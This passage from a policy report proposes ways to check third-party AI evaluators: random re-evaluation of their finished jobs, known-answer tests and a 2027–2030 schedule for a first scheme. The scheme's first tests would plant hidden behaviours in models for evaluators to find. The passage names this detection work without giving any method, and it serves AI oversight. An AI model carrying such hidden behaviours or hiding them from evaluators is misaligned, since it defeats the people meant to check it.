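Scoring evaluators against the majority would punish better methods, as in the earlier example of the evaluator that repaired nine faulty tasks. Consensus results should therefore serve only as private feedback. Any penalty should be based on an independent answer, and the evaluator should be able to appeal with evidence that the answer is wrong.

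### Re-evaluating finished work at random

A regulator could instead check a random sample of an evaluator's finished jobs. Kalkar and colleagues want the oversight body to examine a mix of jobs: some chosen at random, some that are high-stakes and some that have drawn credible complaints. If the body found a conclusion unsupported, the evaluator would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense. An evaluator with serious or repeated problems would get no new assignments until the body had reviewed its approval.

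Such a check covers only the evaluator's records. A full re-evaluation, in which a second evaluator tests the model independently, would reveal more. Kalkar and colleagues' proposed fund would reserve money for repeat evaluations that neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block.

Random re-evaluation has a great advantage over a known test because it covers ordinary work, so evaluators can prepare for it only by improving everything they do. Suppose an evaluator completes 20 jobs a year and four are seriously flawed. If a regulator re-evaluates two at random, it has a 37% chance of picking at least one flawed job. If it re-evaluates five, the chance is 72%. If each re-evaluation costs as much as the original, checking two adds 10% to the year's costs and checking five adds 25%.

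Nobody knows the right answer in a re-evaluation, so two matching results could both be wrong. Re-evaluation also requires the developer to keep the original version of the model available. Rare faults are a particular problem. If one model in 100 has a certain fault, 100 re-evaluations will include only one such model on average, while a test can include ten.

The two methods therefore work best together. Tests with known answers are better for deciding whether to approve an evaluator, because they measure its detection and false-alarm rates directly, while re-evaluation is better for checking that an approved evaluator still works carefully for a paying client.

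### A schedule for a first scheme

A first scheme should cover one kind of work. Finding hidden behaviours would be a good choice, since organisers already know how to plant them. The scheme should begin with feedback only, because the organiser will make mistakes in the early rounds and evaluators will be more willing to share logs and admit errors if poor results carry no penalty. The dates below assume that work starts in January 2027.

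| When | What happens | What the results may be used for |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2027 | The organiser builds and checks the test models, and an outside team tries the whole test | Improving the test |
| July–December 2027 | Round 1 | Private feedback, with an anonymous public summary |
| January–June 2028 | Round 2, with new models | Private feedback, including whether evaluators have fixed earlier faults |
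| July–December 2028 | Round 3, with the first hidden transcripts and random re-evaluations | Corrective action, which the organiser checks |
| 2029 | Rounds 4 to 6 | Approval for this kind of work, or limits after failures in two of these three rounds |
| 2030 onwards | Regular rounds, and tests of other kinds of work | Loss of all approval, once an independent body can hear appeals |

The organiser should promise in writing never to use the results of the feedback rounds for approval, even if a regulator later asks for them. Some evaluators may not try very hard in feedback-only rounds, but the log of hours and costs would help to identify them.

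Each new stage should begin only if the test itself has worked. If nearly every evaluator fails on the same model, the organiser should suspect a problem with the model. The organiser should also invite a few evaluators with strong records on similar models, and postpone any penalties if these evaluators do no better than the rest.

California's criteria are due and Illinois's audits begin a year before this scheme would be ready to support approval. Until the scheme is ready, regulators could require evaluators to take part without requiring them to pass. California's agency could add this requirement to its criteria under SB 813 and ask applicants to show that they had completed a round and investigated any failures.
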